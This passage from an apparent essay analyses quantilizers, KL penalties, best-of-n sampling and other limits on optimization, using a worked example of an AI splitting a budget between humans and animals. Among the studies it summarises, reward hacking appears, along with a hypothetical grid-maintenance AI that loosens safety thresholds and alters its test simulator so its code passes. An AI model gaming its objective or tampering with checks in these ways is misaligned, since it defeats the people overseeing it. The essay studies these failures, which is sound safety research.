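Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022) uses bits of selection to make a different objection. A generative model learns to imitate its training data, so a model trained on human behaviour could serve as the reference distribution. Jermyn argues that quantilizing such a model takes a lot of computation and adds few bits of selection, and that training a bigger model for longer would probably work better. An agent that quantilizes by sampling needs about a hundred samples to gain 6.6 bits and about a million to gain 20.

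### When a few reference plans are extreme

Now suppose that 0.1 percent of reference plans give the animals everything, while the other 99.9 percent follow the same distribution as before. The average share rises only from 1 to 1.1 percent. But these plans score highest, so they are the first to be included in the top fraction q that the quantilizer samples from. They make up a tenth of that fraction when q = 0.01 and all of it when q = 0.001.

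| q | Chance that animals get everything | Average share to animals | Average total W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 2,088 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 4.3% | 5,209 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 15.0% | 15,889 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 100% | 100,000 |

When q falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the humans lose everything here, whereas in the original example they lost about two percent of the budget. A designer who judges the agent by its score would see an improvement at every step, with the largest at the end. *Embedded Agency* warns of this, describing q as a knob that seems to improve performance while raising the risk "until (possibly sudden) failure".

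*Embedded Agency* also explains the appeal of quantilization with a heap of apples. If only one apple in a large heap is rotten, picking at random is very likely safe. But a quantilizer picks only from the options its objective ranks highest, and an impartial objective can rank the bad ones there. If one plan in a thousand is bad and all the bad plans rank in the top 1%, a quantilizer that samples evenly from that 1% has a one in ten chance of picking a bad plan.

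*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies a similar agent in a world where some states are corrupt, meaning the reward observed there can be wrong. The agent explores until it has seen every state, then picks at random among those whose observed reward reaches a threshold and stays there. The paper proves that the agent's average loss, compared with the best it could have done, gets close to zero when corrupt states are a small enough fraction of all states. The agent is safe if high-reward states greatly outnumber corrupt ones. In the animal example at q = 0.01, a tenth of the high-scoring plans are extreme, which is too large a share to meet this condition.

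Taylor's bound holds here, but it limits risk only relative to ordinary behaviour. People choose the extreme plan once in a thousand times, and the quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses it a hundred times as often, or once in ten times. To keep the chance of the extreme plan below one in a million with q = 0.01, the designer needs a reference distribution in which that chance is below one in a hundred million.

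It would be hard to confirm from examples that extreme plans are rare enough. If one plan in a thousand is extreme, a sample of 1,000 plans still has a 37 percent chance of containing none. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in a hundred million, the designer would need about 300 million independent examples, none of them extreme. No such record exists for decisions about large budgets, so the designer would have to rely on a model of what people would do, and any error in the model's estimates of very rare plans would carry over to the quantilizer.

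An obvious remedy is to have the agent pick from the best 1 percent of plans but exclude the best 0.1 percent. This works perfectly in the example, because the excluded plans are exactly the extreme ones. Under the assumptions of Taylor's theorem, though, it makes the agent slightly worse, because the score falls and each remaining plan becomes up to 111 times as likely as in the reference distribution, instead of 100. The remedy makes sense only if the designer has a reason to distrust the top plans in particular, and the designer must also know how many to distrust. If 0.2 percent of reference plans were extreme, half of them would remain after the exclusion, and the agent would still give the animals everything about 11 percent of the time.

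## Penalties for departing from ordinary behaviour, and what has been tested

Quantilizers remain mostly theoretical, but developers already limit optimization in other ways when they train language models and robots. They may penalize a system for departing from a reference distribution, let it pick from only a limited number of attempts, or stop training before the score peaks. These methods resemble quantilization, but some of them give very different results in the running example, where the calculations are again illustrative.

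### The KL penalty

Many language models go through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns from these comparisons to score new responses, and developers then train the language model to get high scores. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a model trained on the score alone may exploit the reward model's errors. Developers therefore usually subtract from the score a penalty for departing from a reference model, often the same language model before this stage of training.

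The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If D(a) is the reference probability of option a and π(a) is the probability that the agent picks it, the divergence is:

KL(π‖D) = Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/D(a))

This is zero if the agent copies the reference distribution, and it grows as the agent favours options that people rarely choose. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. The agent then maximizes:

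Σ π(a)W(a) − (1/β) KL(π‖D)

A larger β means a weaker penalty. (Many texts, including this textbook, use β for the strength of the penalty, which is the inverse.)

To find the best policy, define π*(a) = D(a) exp(βW(a))/Z, where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the agent's objective turns it into:

(1/β) [ln Z − KL(π‖π*)]

Z doesn't depend on the agent's choice, and a divergence is never negative, so the agent does best by choosing π = π*. Each option's probability is then its reference probability times exp(βW), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. With β = 0.01, an advantage of 100 units in W multiplies an option's odds relative to another by about 2.7, and an advantage of 1,000 units multiplies them by about 22,000.

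### A fixed penalty and a fixed limit

In the running example, the reference density is 99(1 − x)^98 and the total is W(x) = 1,000 + 99,000x. With β = 0.01, the penalized policy is proportional to:

(1 − x)^98 exp(990x)

It peaks where 98/(1 − x) = 990, so x ≈ 0.90. The penalized agent therefore gives the animals about 90 percent of the budget, although reference plans give them 1 percent on average.

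The penalty fails to hold the agent back because it is fixed at 100 units of welfare per nat of divergence when β = 0.01. The agent departs from the reference distribution by about 225 nats, which incurs a penalty of about 22,500 units but gains about 88,000. If there were a tenth as many animals to help, the slope of W would fall to 9,000 and the same penalty would put the most likely share at zero.

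| Animals the whole budget could help | Most likely share to animals | Average share to animals | Humans helped on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0% | 5.5% | 945 |
| 200 million | 48% | 48% | 521 |
| 500 million | 80% | 80% | 202 |
| 1 billion | 90% | 90% | 100 |
| 10 billion | 99% | 99% | 10 |

A quantilizer with q = 0.01 gives the animals 5.5 percent on average in every row. The KL penalty restores the sensitivity to head counts and moral weights that quantilization removes, which is an advantage when little is at stake. If an animal's moral weight is 1.1 in a million, the penalized agent leaves the average share at about 1 percent, while the quantilizer still raises it to 5.5 percent for almost no gain.

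A designer can instead set a fixed limit on the total divergence. The best policy still has the form D(a) exp(βW(a))/Z, but β now takes the value that brings the policy's divergence to the limit. If there are ten times as many animals, β falls to about a tenth and the split stays the same. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a divergence of ln(100), or about 4.6 nats. An agent with that limit gives the animals about 7.2 percent on average, however many there are.

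The limit controls only an average, though. Suppose again that one reference plan in a thousand gives the animals everything. The quantilizer chooses such a plan one time in ten, but the agent with a limit of 4.6 nats chooses it about three times in four. The agent can make the plan 750 times as likely because only the logarithm of that increase enters the average, and it can stay close to ordinary behaviour the rest of the time. With the fixed penalty at β = 0.01, the agent is practically certain to choose such a plan, even with only 100 million animals.

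### Best-of-n sampling

In best-of-n sampling, a system generates n responses and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that this is simple and needs no extra training, but warns that choosing the top response can worsen reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the objective.

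Best-of-n comes close to a quantilizer with q = 1/n. An option can be chosen only if it appears among the n draws, so its probability of being chosen is at most n times its reference probability. Taylor's bound on hidden cost relies on the same inequality. In the running example, an agent that draws 100 plans and takes the highest-scoring one gives the animals 5.1 percent on average, compared with 5.5 percent for the quantilizer. If one reference plan in a thousand is extreme, best-of-100 picks an extreme plan about 9.5 percent of the time, and best-of-1,000 about 63 percent.

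Like a quantilizer, best-of-n uses only the ranking of the candidates, not the sizes of their scores. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that best-of-n is close to optimal for win rate, which measures how often one response beats another, but not for expected reward. A welfare objective depends on how much better one plan is than another, so a method with a high win rate can still produce much less welfare than is possible.

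### Early stopping

Early stopping ends training while the system is still improving on its objective. Under one idealized learning rule, the probability of each plan grows in proportion to how far its score exceeds the current average. After training for a time t, the policy is D(a) exp(tW(a))/Z, the same as under a KL penalty with β = t.

In the running example, stopping at t = 0.001 gives the animals about 8 percent on average, while stopping at t = 0.002 gives them 50 percent. A designer who didn't know when this rise would come could easily train for too long. With ten times as many animals, the rise would come ten times sooner.

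Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can predict at what point further optimization of a general-purpose AI will start to work against its developers' intentions. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimization. But their argument doesn't establish where that limit should be, and in the example a small difference in the limit determines who gets half the budget.

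### Catastrophe and Goldilocks' Law

Two theoretical papers examine what happens without such a limit. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies an agent that knows its environment perfectly and maximizes a fixed proxy objective. Like a welfare total, the proxy scores only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them.

They define performance as catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold set between two baselines. One is the best an agent can do with no information about its environment or what the designer wants. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over. The other is what happens when a capable agent maximizes an arbitrary objective, which could lead it to rearrange the world in ways nobody wants.

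Marklund and colleagues prove that avoiding catastrophe requires the proxy to contain a minimum amount of information about the designer's true preferences. This minimum is the product of 1/p and a factor that grows as safe outcomes become rarer. Here p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. If p is tiny, the agent probably can't reach any single safe outcome the designer describes, so the designer has to supply a long list of alternatives.

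Their example is an AI that maintains an energy grid's software. If its objective rewards fewer outages and passing simulation tests, the AI could loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and alter the simulator so that its code still passes. Describing a single safe future for the grid might take terabytes of data, and the designer might need millions or billions of such descriptions.

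The main bound assumes that the true values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and extend the result to groups of outcomes that share a value, assuming independence only between groups. They argue that the information required could still be enormous.

A welfare total is very different from this because, if value is a weighted sum, a single moral weight fixes the value of every split in the running example, and the designer can state that weight in a few digits. The bound becomes relevant only if the sum omits something that varies irregularly from one outcome to the next.

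Marklund and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. They add a KL penalty that keeps the agent close to the best policies available without information. With this penalty, some proxy and some level of optimization pressure will do better than those policies, however little the designer can communicate, as long as the policies aren't always equally good. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find this level, and the improvement may be very small. It also assumes that the reference behaviour is harmless.

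### Objectives with the wrong exchange rates

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies a case closer to the problem of moral weights. Its "tradeoff proxies" include everything people care about and always count more of each thing as better, but they may set the wrong exchange rates between them. In one example, a restaurant AI's objective includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but the AI gives up satisfaction entirely to serve as many meals as possible.

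They look at states in which improving one thing must make another worse. If people put a very low value on one of these states, some tradeoff proxy leads a sufficiently powerful optimizer to it. In the running example, every split is such a state, because helping more animals always means helping fewer humans. So if people consider x = 1 disastrous, an objective can always value human welfare and still lead there.

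In another version of their model, an objective can agree closely with human values in almost every state and still give its highest score to the worst state. Cross and colleagues stress that they have shown only that such objectives exist, not that training is likely to produce them. They suggest quantilizers as a possible approach but don't analyse how one would perform.

Their results about catastrophe concern optimization power that grows without limit. One of their optimizers uses the same formula as the KL-penalized policy, with power k in place of β. If scores lie between 0 and 1, this optimizer makes no state more than e^k times as likely as before, so a one-in-a-billion disaster stays rare at k = 5. But in the running example βW varies by 990, and a bound of e^990 gives no protection. A KL penalty works like a quantilizer only if the designer keeps the range of scores small relative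 to the penalty.

### Early tests of quantilizers

Carey tested quantilizers on three tasks with deliberately flawed objectives. In Mountain Car, the agent scored points for moving right rather than for reaching the finish. In Hopper, a simulated robot scored points for leaning forward rather than for moving forward without falling. In Video Pinball, the agent could raise its score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as a hidden cost.

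People supplied 901 demonstrations for Mountain Car, 3,835 for Hopper and 380 for Video Pinball. Carey ranked them by the flawed objective and trained each quantilizer to imitate a top fraction of them. For comparison, one agent imitated all the demonstrations and another maximized the flawed objective.

The quantilizers outperformed the maximizer on the true objective in all three tasks, but the only one that clearly beat plain imitation was the quantilizer with q = 0.01 in Hopper. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The theoretical guarantee applied only in Video Pinball, because the hidden cost there could never turn into a benefit. A small q leaves little data to learn from, since the best 1 percent of 380 games is fewer than four games.

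The 2017 work on corrupted rewards, introduced earlier, includes a simpler test. An agent moved around a grid of 25 squares, one of which displayed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing. One, two or four other squares were worth 0.9, and the rest were worth 0.1. With four squares worth 0.9, a standard learning agent earned an average true reward of about 0.01 because it stayed on the corrupt square. Quantilizers earned between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on their threshold.

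With only one good square, the quantilizers earned between 0.05 and 0.38, so their advantage depended on good high-scoring options outnumbering bad ones. Randomness alone did not help much. An agent that chose moves at random, with better odds for higher-scoring moves, earned only 0.11 with four good squares.

### Over-optimization in newer systems

More recent experiments mostly test best-of-n and KL penalties. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a simulated robot that handled objects while avoiding obstacles and human hands. The robot proposed up to 75 short action sequences at a time, and a verifier predicted their results and picked the best. The researchers added errors to the verifier, such as noise in the predicted positions of objects, and ran each of 60 task cases ten times for each type of error and each n.

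When n rose from 1 to 75, the share of runs in which the robot finished its task safely changed as follows:

| Verifier | Safe completion, n = 1 | Safe completion, n = 75 | Runs with a violation, n = 1 | Runs with a violation, n = 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 43.8% | 49.8% | 10.3% | 4.5% |
| With added errors | 43.8% | 47.0% | 10.3% | 9.1% |

So more selection still helped on average, but errors removed most of the safety gain, and in some tasks more selection did harm. When the verifier overestimated how strongly the robot's arm would respond, safe completion on the hardest tasks involving people fell from 82 to 70 percent as n rose from 30 to 75, and violations rose from 10 to 18 percent. Khattar and colleagues chose these tasks because they showed a strong effect, and each figure comes from only 50 runs.

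They then tried a softer rule that picks among the 75 candidates at random, with odds that rise exponentially with the score. This is the KL-penalized policy applied to a sample. With the overestimating verifier, it raised safe completion across all tasks from 47.8 to 52.2 percent and reduced violations from 9.5 to 7.2 percent. The gains were smaller with noisy positions, and no single setting worked best for every error. The rule also divides scores by how much they typically vary between candidates. A designer could do the same with welfare totals, which would stop a tenfold increase in the number of animals from weakening the penalty.

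*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) explains the harm from larger n statistically, by treating best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring right answers and the highest-scoring wrong ones. Suppose a system gives equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and the scores of each follow a bell curve. Right answers average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 2. Right answers are then more common among scores above 1, but above 4 wrong answers are about 17 times as common as right ones. A moderate n therefore improves the result, but a very large n selects mostly wrong answers.

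*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found that true reward also eventually fell as n grew when it made a proxy's highest scores unreliable. If true reward rises and then falls only once, a designer who can measure it could stop at the first sign of decline. *Whether or Where?* (2026) gives conditions under which this is safe, because once another sample stops helping, no later sample helps. But according to the paper, a mixture of easy and hard tasks can have several peaks.

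A KL penalty doesn't reliably solve the problem either. *ARMOR* (2026) tested penalties on language models at the stage of training where over-optimization begins. At a penalty strength of 0.1, the model improved briefly and then became unstable. At 1.0, the penalty discouraged all departures from the reference model alike.

### Errors with heavy tails

Whether a KL penalty works depends partly on how often the objective is wrong by a huge amount. Errors are heavy-tailed if extreme values are rare but still much more common than under a bell curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a weak KL penalty can still lead to very good results if errors are light-tailed, but that if they are heavy-tailed, an agent can get an arbitrarily high score while doing no more good than the reference model.

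Suppose one option in a trillion has a score inflated by at least a million units. If an agent picks such options one time in a thousand, they inflate its average score by at least 1,000 units. Its divergence from ordinary behaviour is only about 0.02 nats, because it acts normally the other 999 times. Under Taylor's bound, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would pick such options at most once in ten billion times.

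Kwa and colleagues measured existing reward models and found that the models' errors were consistent with light tails. They caution that future sources of reward could have heavy-tailed errors, since heavy-tailed distributions are common in the real world.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, a family of measures that can give more weight to large changes in probability. In its experiments, stronger versions kept the proxy score closer to the true reward than a KL penalty did. The most extreme measure in the family is the logarithm of the largest factor by which any option's probability has grown. A quantilizer caps this quantity at ln(1/q), so the results offer indirect support for limiting the increase in each option's probability and not only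 the average change.

Welfare estimates could well have heavy-tailed errors, because they multiply several uncertain numbers, such as how many creatures there are and how intensely each can feel, and the product can be wrong by many orders of magnitude. In the running example, an error in a single moral weight distorts all splits in proportion, so it doesn't make one rare plan look exceptionally good. The danger is greater if the agent can choose among many kinds of creature, because the kind with the highest estimated total may be the one whose welfare the designer has overestimated most.

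### Testing a welfare objective

None of these experiments uses an objective that weighs humans against animals, and each relies on a true score that the researchers know. Carey had the original rules of the games, and Khattar and colleagues had an accurate simulator. Nobody has a comparable standard for the welfare of insects. An experimenter could test how well a method tolerates an error in the animals' moral weight by multiplying that weight by fifty and measuring how far the agent's allocation moves, but this would not show which weight was right.

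Khattar and colleagues also distinguish two reasons their robot chose unsafe actions. Sometimes the verifier failed to predict the violation. Other times it predicted the violation correctly, but progress on the task outweighed the safety penalty, which can happen even with a perfect verifier. The extreme allocation in the running example is the second kind. The prediction that humans will lose all 1,000 units is correct, and the objective still ranks x = 1 highest. Better predictions would therefore not prevent this choice, and a test that counted every such choice as a failure would assume from the start that the objective is wrong.

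Ordinary tests, like samples of reference plans, are too small to rule out rare disasters. Even if 600 trials produced no extreme allocation, one could still occur in every 200 decisions.

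## The reference distribution as a moral assumption

A quantilizer's guarantee limits its harm only relative to the harm of ordinary behaviour. A hundred times as much harm may be tolerable if ordinary behaviour is nearly harmless, but not if it is already terrible. A designer who relies on the guarantee therefore has to judge how harmful ordinary behaviour is, and people disagree deeply about that when the objective covers animals.

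### Carey's robust reward problem

Carey sets out what the designer has to assume in a framework called the robust reward problem. It has four parts:

- the actions available to the agent
- an explicit reward U(a), which is the score the designer wrote down
- a set of possible implicit rewards I(a), which cover whatever the designer cares about but left out
- demonstrations D, which show how often people take each action

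An action's true value is U(a) + I(a), where I(a) is the implicit reward, the value that the designer left out of U. The agent doesn't know the implicit reward, so it looks for the strategy with the best worst case. If the implicit reward could be anything, every strategy could do arbitrarily badly, so Carey keeps the assumption that ordinary behaviour loses at most k units on average through what the designer left out. The reasoning is that teachers may leave things out of their instructions, but must then get those things right when they demonstrate the task.

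This demand is fair for someone teaching a simulated robot to walk. For a welfare objective, it means that people's ordinary treatment of animals must make up for whatever the designer forgot about how to treat them.

The best strategy depends on what else the designer assumes about the implicit reward. Quantilization is best when hidden benefits are limited but hidden losses are not.

Now suppose that hidden losses can't exceed some amount c, while hidden benefits have no limit. A maximizer is certain to get at least its top score minus c, and an agent that copies people is certain to get at least their average score minus k. Carey proves that any other strategy guarantees at most a weighted average of these two amounts, so no strategy has a higher guarantee than the better of maximizing and copying.

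In the running example, again with illustrative calculations, the maximizer guarantees 100,000 − c and the imitator 1,990 − k. Suppose the designer thinks that the humans' loss at x = 1 is at most ten times as bad as the 1,000 units the objective counts, and that no plan has a larger hidden loss. Then c is 9,000, and giving the animals everything guarantees 91,000 units. Worst-case reasoning was supposed to prevent this extreme allocation, but it now leads the designer to choose it, because the designer has assumed a limit on how bad losing the humans could be.

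If hidden losses and hidden benefits are both unlimited, only copying people guarantees a limit on expected hidden loss. Any other strategy takes some actions more often than people do and others less often. The actions it takes more often could have a huge hidden loss, and those it takes less often could have a hidden benefit that exactly offsets the loss in ordinary behaviour but not under the new strategy.

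Carey places fully general, autonomous tasks in this case, since their benefits and harms could be astronomical. He suggests that developers could still build systems that imitate human reasoning, which might think much faster than people but not better. In decisions about animals, the only strategy with a guarantee would also reproduce the treatment that an impartial objective was supposed to improve.

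### What ordinary conduct costs

Taylor's bound limits a quantilizer's expected cost to 1/q times the expected cost of ordinary behaviour. The bound also applies to costs that the objective already counts, so a designer can check what it guarantees under different moral views.

Suppose first that animals matter exactly as much as the objective assumes, and let a plan's cost be how far it falls short of the best possible total of 100,000. Ordinary plans fall short by 98,010 units on average. With q = 0.1, the bound is 980,100 units. This bound rules out nothing, because even the worst plan in the example, which gives the animals nothing, falls short by only 99,000.

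Now suppose that animals don't matter, so the only cost is the help humans lose. Under ordinary plans, humans lose 10 units on average. With q = 0.1, the bound on their average loss is 100 units, so they keep at least 900 of their 1,000 units on average. To someone with this view, ordinary conduct is a sensible anchor and the guarantee is worth having.

More generally, the bound is informative only if q is larger than the average cost of ordinary conduct divided by the worst possible cost. On the first view this ratio is 0.99, so almost any departure from ordinary conduct makes the bound useless. On the second it is 0.01.

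Some people would object that failing to help an animal is not the same as harming it. Counting only direct harm reduces the harm attributed to ordinary conduct, but still includes harm from farming. Suppose ordinary plans involve buying food from farms with 100,000 hens, and each hen spends the year halfway between neutral and the worst welfare it can have. If a chicken's welfare range is a tenth of a human's and one unit is a year of human life in full health, these farms do 5,000 units of harm. With Rethink Priorities' median estimate of 0.332, they do 16,600. If hens feel nothing, the farms do them no harm. For q = 0.01, the bound on this harm could therefore be anywhere from zero to 1.66 million units.

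An agent whose objective counts hens would probably do far less harm than this, because it would rank plans with better farms higher. A designer who is confident about how much hens matter can therefore rely on the objective to protect them. The bound can't be calculated by someone who has no idea how much they matter, but it helps a designer who has partly answered the moral question and is at least confident that ordinary conduct does little harm of the kinds the objective misses.

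There are general reasons to doubt that it does so little. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that our society is probably guilty of serious wrongdoing that it doesn't recognise. One of his arguments is that most other societies have been. He gives the example of the Romans, who thought themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, but still owned slaves and crucified people. His other argument is that our practices could be badly wrong in many different ways. Even if each is unlikely, the chance that we are wrong in at least one of them may be high. With twenty independent possibilities at 5 percent each, for example, it is 64 percent.

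A blog post with the same title, *The possibility of an ongoing moral catastrophe*, argues that the catastrophe is already happening on the farms that produce nearly all our meat. Williams's argument doesn't depend on that example. If he is right, a designer should expect k to be large even without knowing which practices make it large.

### Whose behaviour counts as ordinary

The obvious reference distribution is a record of what people do, but somebody has to choose which people to include. In Carey's experiments, he and one student volunteer supplied the demonstrations for Hopper, the simulated robot. The choice of people hardly matters for teaching a robot to hop, but it matters a great deal when their budgets serve as the reference for dividing resources between humans and animals.

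The table compares four possible records. The objective and q = 0.01 stay the same throughout, and only the people change.

| Record of past budgets | Average share to animals in the record | Average share the quantilizer gives | Humans helped on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original reference distribution | 1% | 5.5% | 945 |
| One person in 100 gives animals 20% on average, the rest as before | 1.2% | 21% | 791 |
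| Everyone gives animals 20% on average | 20% | 75% | 253 |
| One person in 100 gives animals everything, the rest as before | 2% | 100% | 0 |

(The more generous givers follow a density of 4(1 − x)^3.)

The first two records look almost the same on average, but the second leads to nearly four times as much help for animals. With the second record, about 78 percent of the quantilizer's choices come from the generous 1 percent of people. Ordinary behaviour as a whole favours humans, but a quantilizer copies the part its objective ranks highest. A small group of animal advocates could therefore largely determine the outcome, and whoever decides whether to include them has more influence than someone who changes q by a factor of ten.

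People almost never give insects everything, which makes recorded behaviour the most promising reference for preventing that outcome. But a record doesn't cover every situation, so the designer needs a model of what people would do in new ones. A perfect model of one person in one situation might predict a single action with near certainty, leaving the quantilizer almost no alternatives. The designer could restore some variety by changing details of the situation, such as the order of the options, but would then have to decide which changes to allow.

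An imperfect model has a more serious problem. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, study agents that pay a KL penalty for departing from a learned imitation of trusted people. Their imitator weighs every computable hypothesis about how people act and gives simpler hypotheses more weight. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take any hypothesis that fits the record. There is a slightly longer one on which people act in the same way until some unprecedented event, and then pursue the agent's objective as far as possible.
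2. Because the event has never happened, the record fits both hypotheses equally well.
3. If the second takes n more bits to describe, the imitator still gives it at least 2^−n times the weight of the first.
4. After the event, an agent can therefore pursue its objective almost without limit and pay only a small penalty, even if real people would never act that way.

More data hardly helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

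The same reasoning applies to quantilizers. If n is 20, the imitator assigns a probability of about one in a million to unlimited pursuit of the objective, and a quantilizer with a q of one in a million might choose only that. An AI that takes over the budget of a whole economy would be in an unprecedented situation, and "give the animals everything" is a simple rule.

The theorem concerns an ideal imitator that nobody can build. To see whether the problem arises in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent with a penalty for departing from a language model. The language model gave some probability to simple behaviours that should have had none, and the agent exploited this. The researchers described the result as bad but not catastrophic, and thought the systems of the time were too weak to show the full failure.

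One remedy is the imitator described in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). It deliberately underestimates the probability of each action, and the remaining probability is its chance of asking the demonstrator what to do. It asks less often as it learns. If an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, the method limits how likely it is with the imitator in charge. Cohen and colleagues propose this imitator as the reference in their 2024 paper, but the exact version takes too much computation to run, so they couldn't test it.

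Even a perfect version would limit only what people rarely do. The 2024 paper requires only that the people in the record can be trusted to avoid the particular outcomes the designer fears. They meet that condition if the designer fears that insects will get everything, but not if the designer fears factory farming.

### References that try to improve on behaviour

A designer could instead use the choices people would endorse after careful reflection. This might exclude practices that people continue out of habit or to save money, and it would probably favour animals more than recorded behaviour does.

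But it could also make the extreme allocation more likely. Almost nobody gives insects everything now, but some people might decide they should after reading Sebo's argument and thinking it through. If one reflective person in a hundred did, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would give the animals everything, as in the last row of the table. A larger q would reduce this risk, but to choose it the designer would have to know in advance how many people would accept the conclusion.

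Nobody can record the choices people would endorse on reflection, so someone has to specify what counts as reflection, including how long people think and whose arguments they hear. Even people who campaign for animals disagree about whether some farmed animals have lives worth living and how far humans should intervene in nature. If designers knew what people would endorse, they could write much of it into the objective and would need a quantilizer less. The reflective reference would still be useful if reflection left people divided, because a distribution can represent several views without choosing between them.

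An existing language model can supply the reference distribution. *Explained simply*, a LessWrong discussion of quantilizers, suggests using the output of a model trained to predict text but not yet trained with reinforcement learning. This makes sense only if the designer trusts the model to predict safe behaviour.

The designer could also try to make the model imitate better people. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers a prompt that describes the writer as a good person with a certain task. But the model may imitate someone who only believes they are good. Where animals are concerned, this problem arises even with sincere and decent people, since someone who is good by most people's standards may never think about where their eggs come from.

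The prompt also weakens the guarantee. Carey observes that a language model can be treated as a quantilizer whose q is the probability that a human would write the prompt. Each continuation is then at most 1/q times as likely as the prompt and continuation together are in ordinary writing. Requests to divide an economy's resources between humans and insects are rare. If one text in a billion starts with such a request, the bound on hidden harm is a billion times its ordinary level. Picking the best 1 percent of the answers multiplies the bound by another hundred.

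What people write also differs from what they do. Philosophers and novelists have described worlds given over to ants far more often than anyone has tried to create one, so extreme plans are probably more common in a language model's output than in real budgets. The output overrepresents the views of people who write a lot, and the company that selects the training text decides which of those views to include. In the discussion below *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a commenter argues that an unsafe training distribution is a bigger danger than the selection a quantilizer adds. On that view, a designer should put more effort into checking the reference than choosing q.

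### The charge of status quo bias

The limit on how much more likely a quantilizer can make a plan applies to good plans as well as bad ones. Suppose one Roman plan in a million would have freed every slave. A quantilizer with Roman behaviour as its reference and q = 0.01 would have chosen such a plan at most once in ten thousand decisions, even if its objective ranked emancipation first.

Arbital's *Mild optimization* raises this problem in general terms. If good long-run outcomes are very improbable given the status quo, a quantilizer will tend to fall short of them. In the running example, if the right split is half and half, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has about a 10^-28 chance of giving the animals at least half.

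Critics can fairly call this status quo bias, favouring an arrangement because it already exists. People spend very little on animals, but that is no evidence that they should spend so little. Yet a quantilizer has almost no chance of choosing a generous plan, purely because people rarely choose one.

The best reply is that a designer can use ordinary conduct as an anchor without approving of it. People have lived with its effects long enough to notice many of its harms, whereas they don't know what hidden harms a radically different world would have. Mistakes made by staying close to ordinary conduct are also easier to correct than mistakes made by moving far from it. If the animals get 5.5 percent and turn out to deserve half, later budgets can give them more, but if an AI wrongly replaces humanity with ants, nobody will be left to reverse it.

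Williams gives a similar reason for caution. He argues that we are probably making moral mistakes we don't yet recognise, so we should save resources and stay flexible enough to change our policies quickly once we find them. He also thinks the research needed to find these mistakes is urgent. An agent would fit this advice if it improved on ordinary conduct by a limited amount while people investigated what animals feel and how much it matters.

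The reply is weaker from the animals' point of view. A hen that spends its life in a cage while people decide does not benefit from a later reform, so waiting does irreversible harm too. The reply also assumes that someone will update the reference distribution as moral views change. Without updates, an agent whose reference distribution came from one decade's conduct would preserve that decade's mistakes.

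A quantilizer also doesn't distinguish between reversible and irreversible mistakes. Ordinary conduct includes irreversible acts, such as destroying the last habitat of a species. If plans that include such acts score highest, a quantilizer will favour them like any other high-scoring plans. A designer who wants the reference distribution mainly to protect against irreversible mistakes would have to remove these plans from it or penalize them separately.

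## Limiting optimization compared with capping moral weight

A designer who doubts that ordinary conduct is a good baseline can instead let the agent maximize an objective that caps moral weight. A cap can stop the agent from spending the whole budget on animals because their many small benefits add up to a large total. But the designer must then decide how much animals matter, and different caps imply very different answers. The calculations below are again illustrative.

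### Three kinds of cap

A weight ceiling limits how much each animal can count. In the example, animals and humans tie at a weight of one in a million. A ceiling changes the result only if it is below that weight, and the maximizer then switches straight from x = 1 to x = 0. With ten times as many animals, they tie at one in ten million. A designer therefore can't choose a ceiling that protects humans without first counting the animals.

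Tying weights to brain size doesn't solve this. If weight followed the logarithm of the number of synapses (connections between nerve cells), a human with about 10^14 synapses would get a weight of 14 and an ant with about 10^8 would get 8. The designer could instead give zero weight to every species with fewer than a billion synapses, which would exclude nearly all insects. Maximization would then favor whichever species above the cutoff produces the most welfare per unit of resources.

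A class cap limits how much all the animals can count together. Suppose the objective counts their welfare only up to 10,000 units:

W(x) = 1,000(1 − x) + min(100,000x, 10,000)

Up to x = 0.10, each percent of the budget that goes to the animals adds 990 units. After that, each percent takes 10 units from humans and adds nothing, so the maximizer stops at x = 0.10, where it helps 900 humans and 100 million animals. Changing the weight alone would not make it prefer this moderate split.

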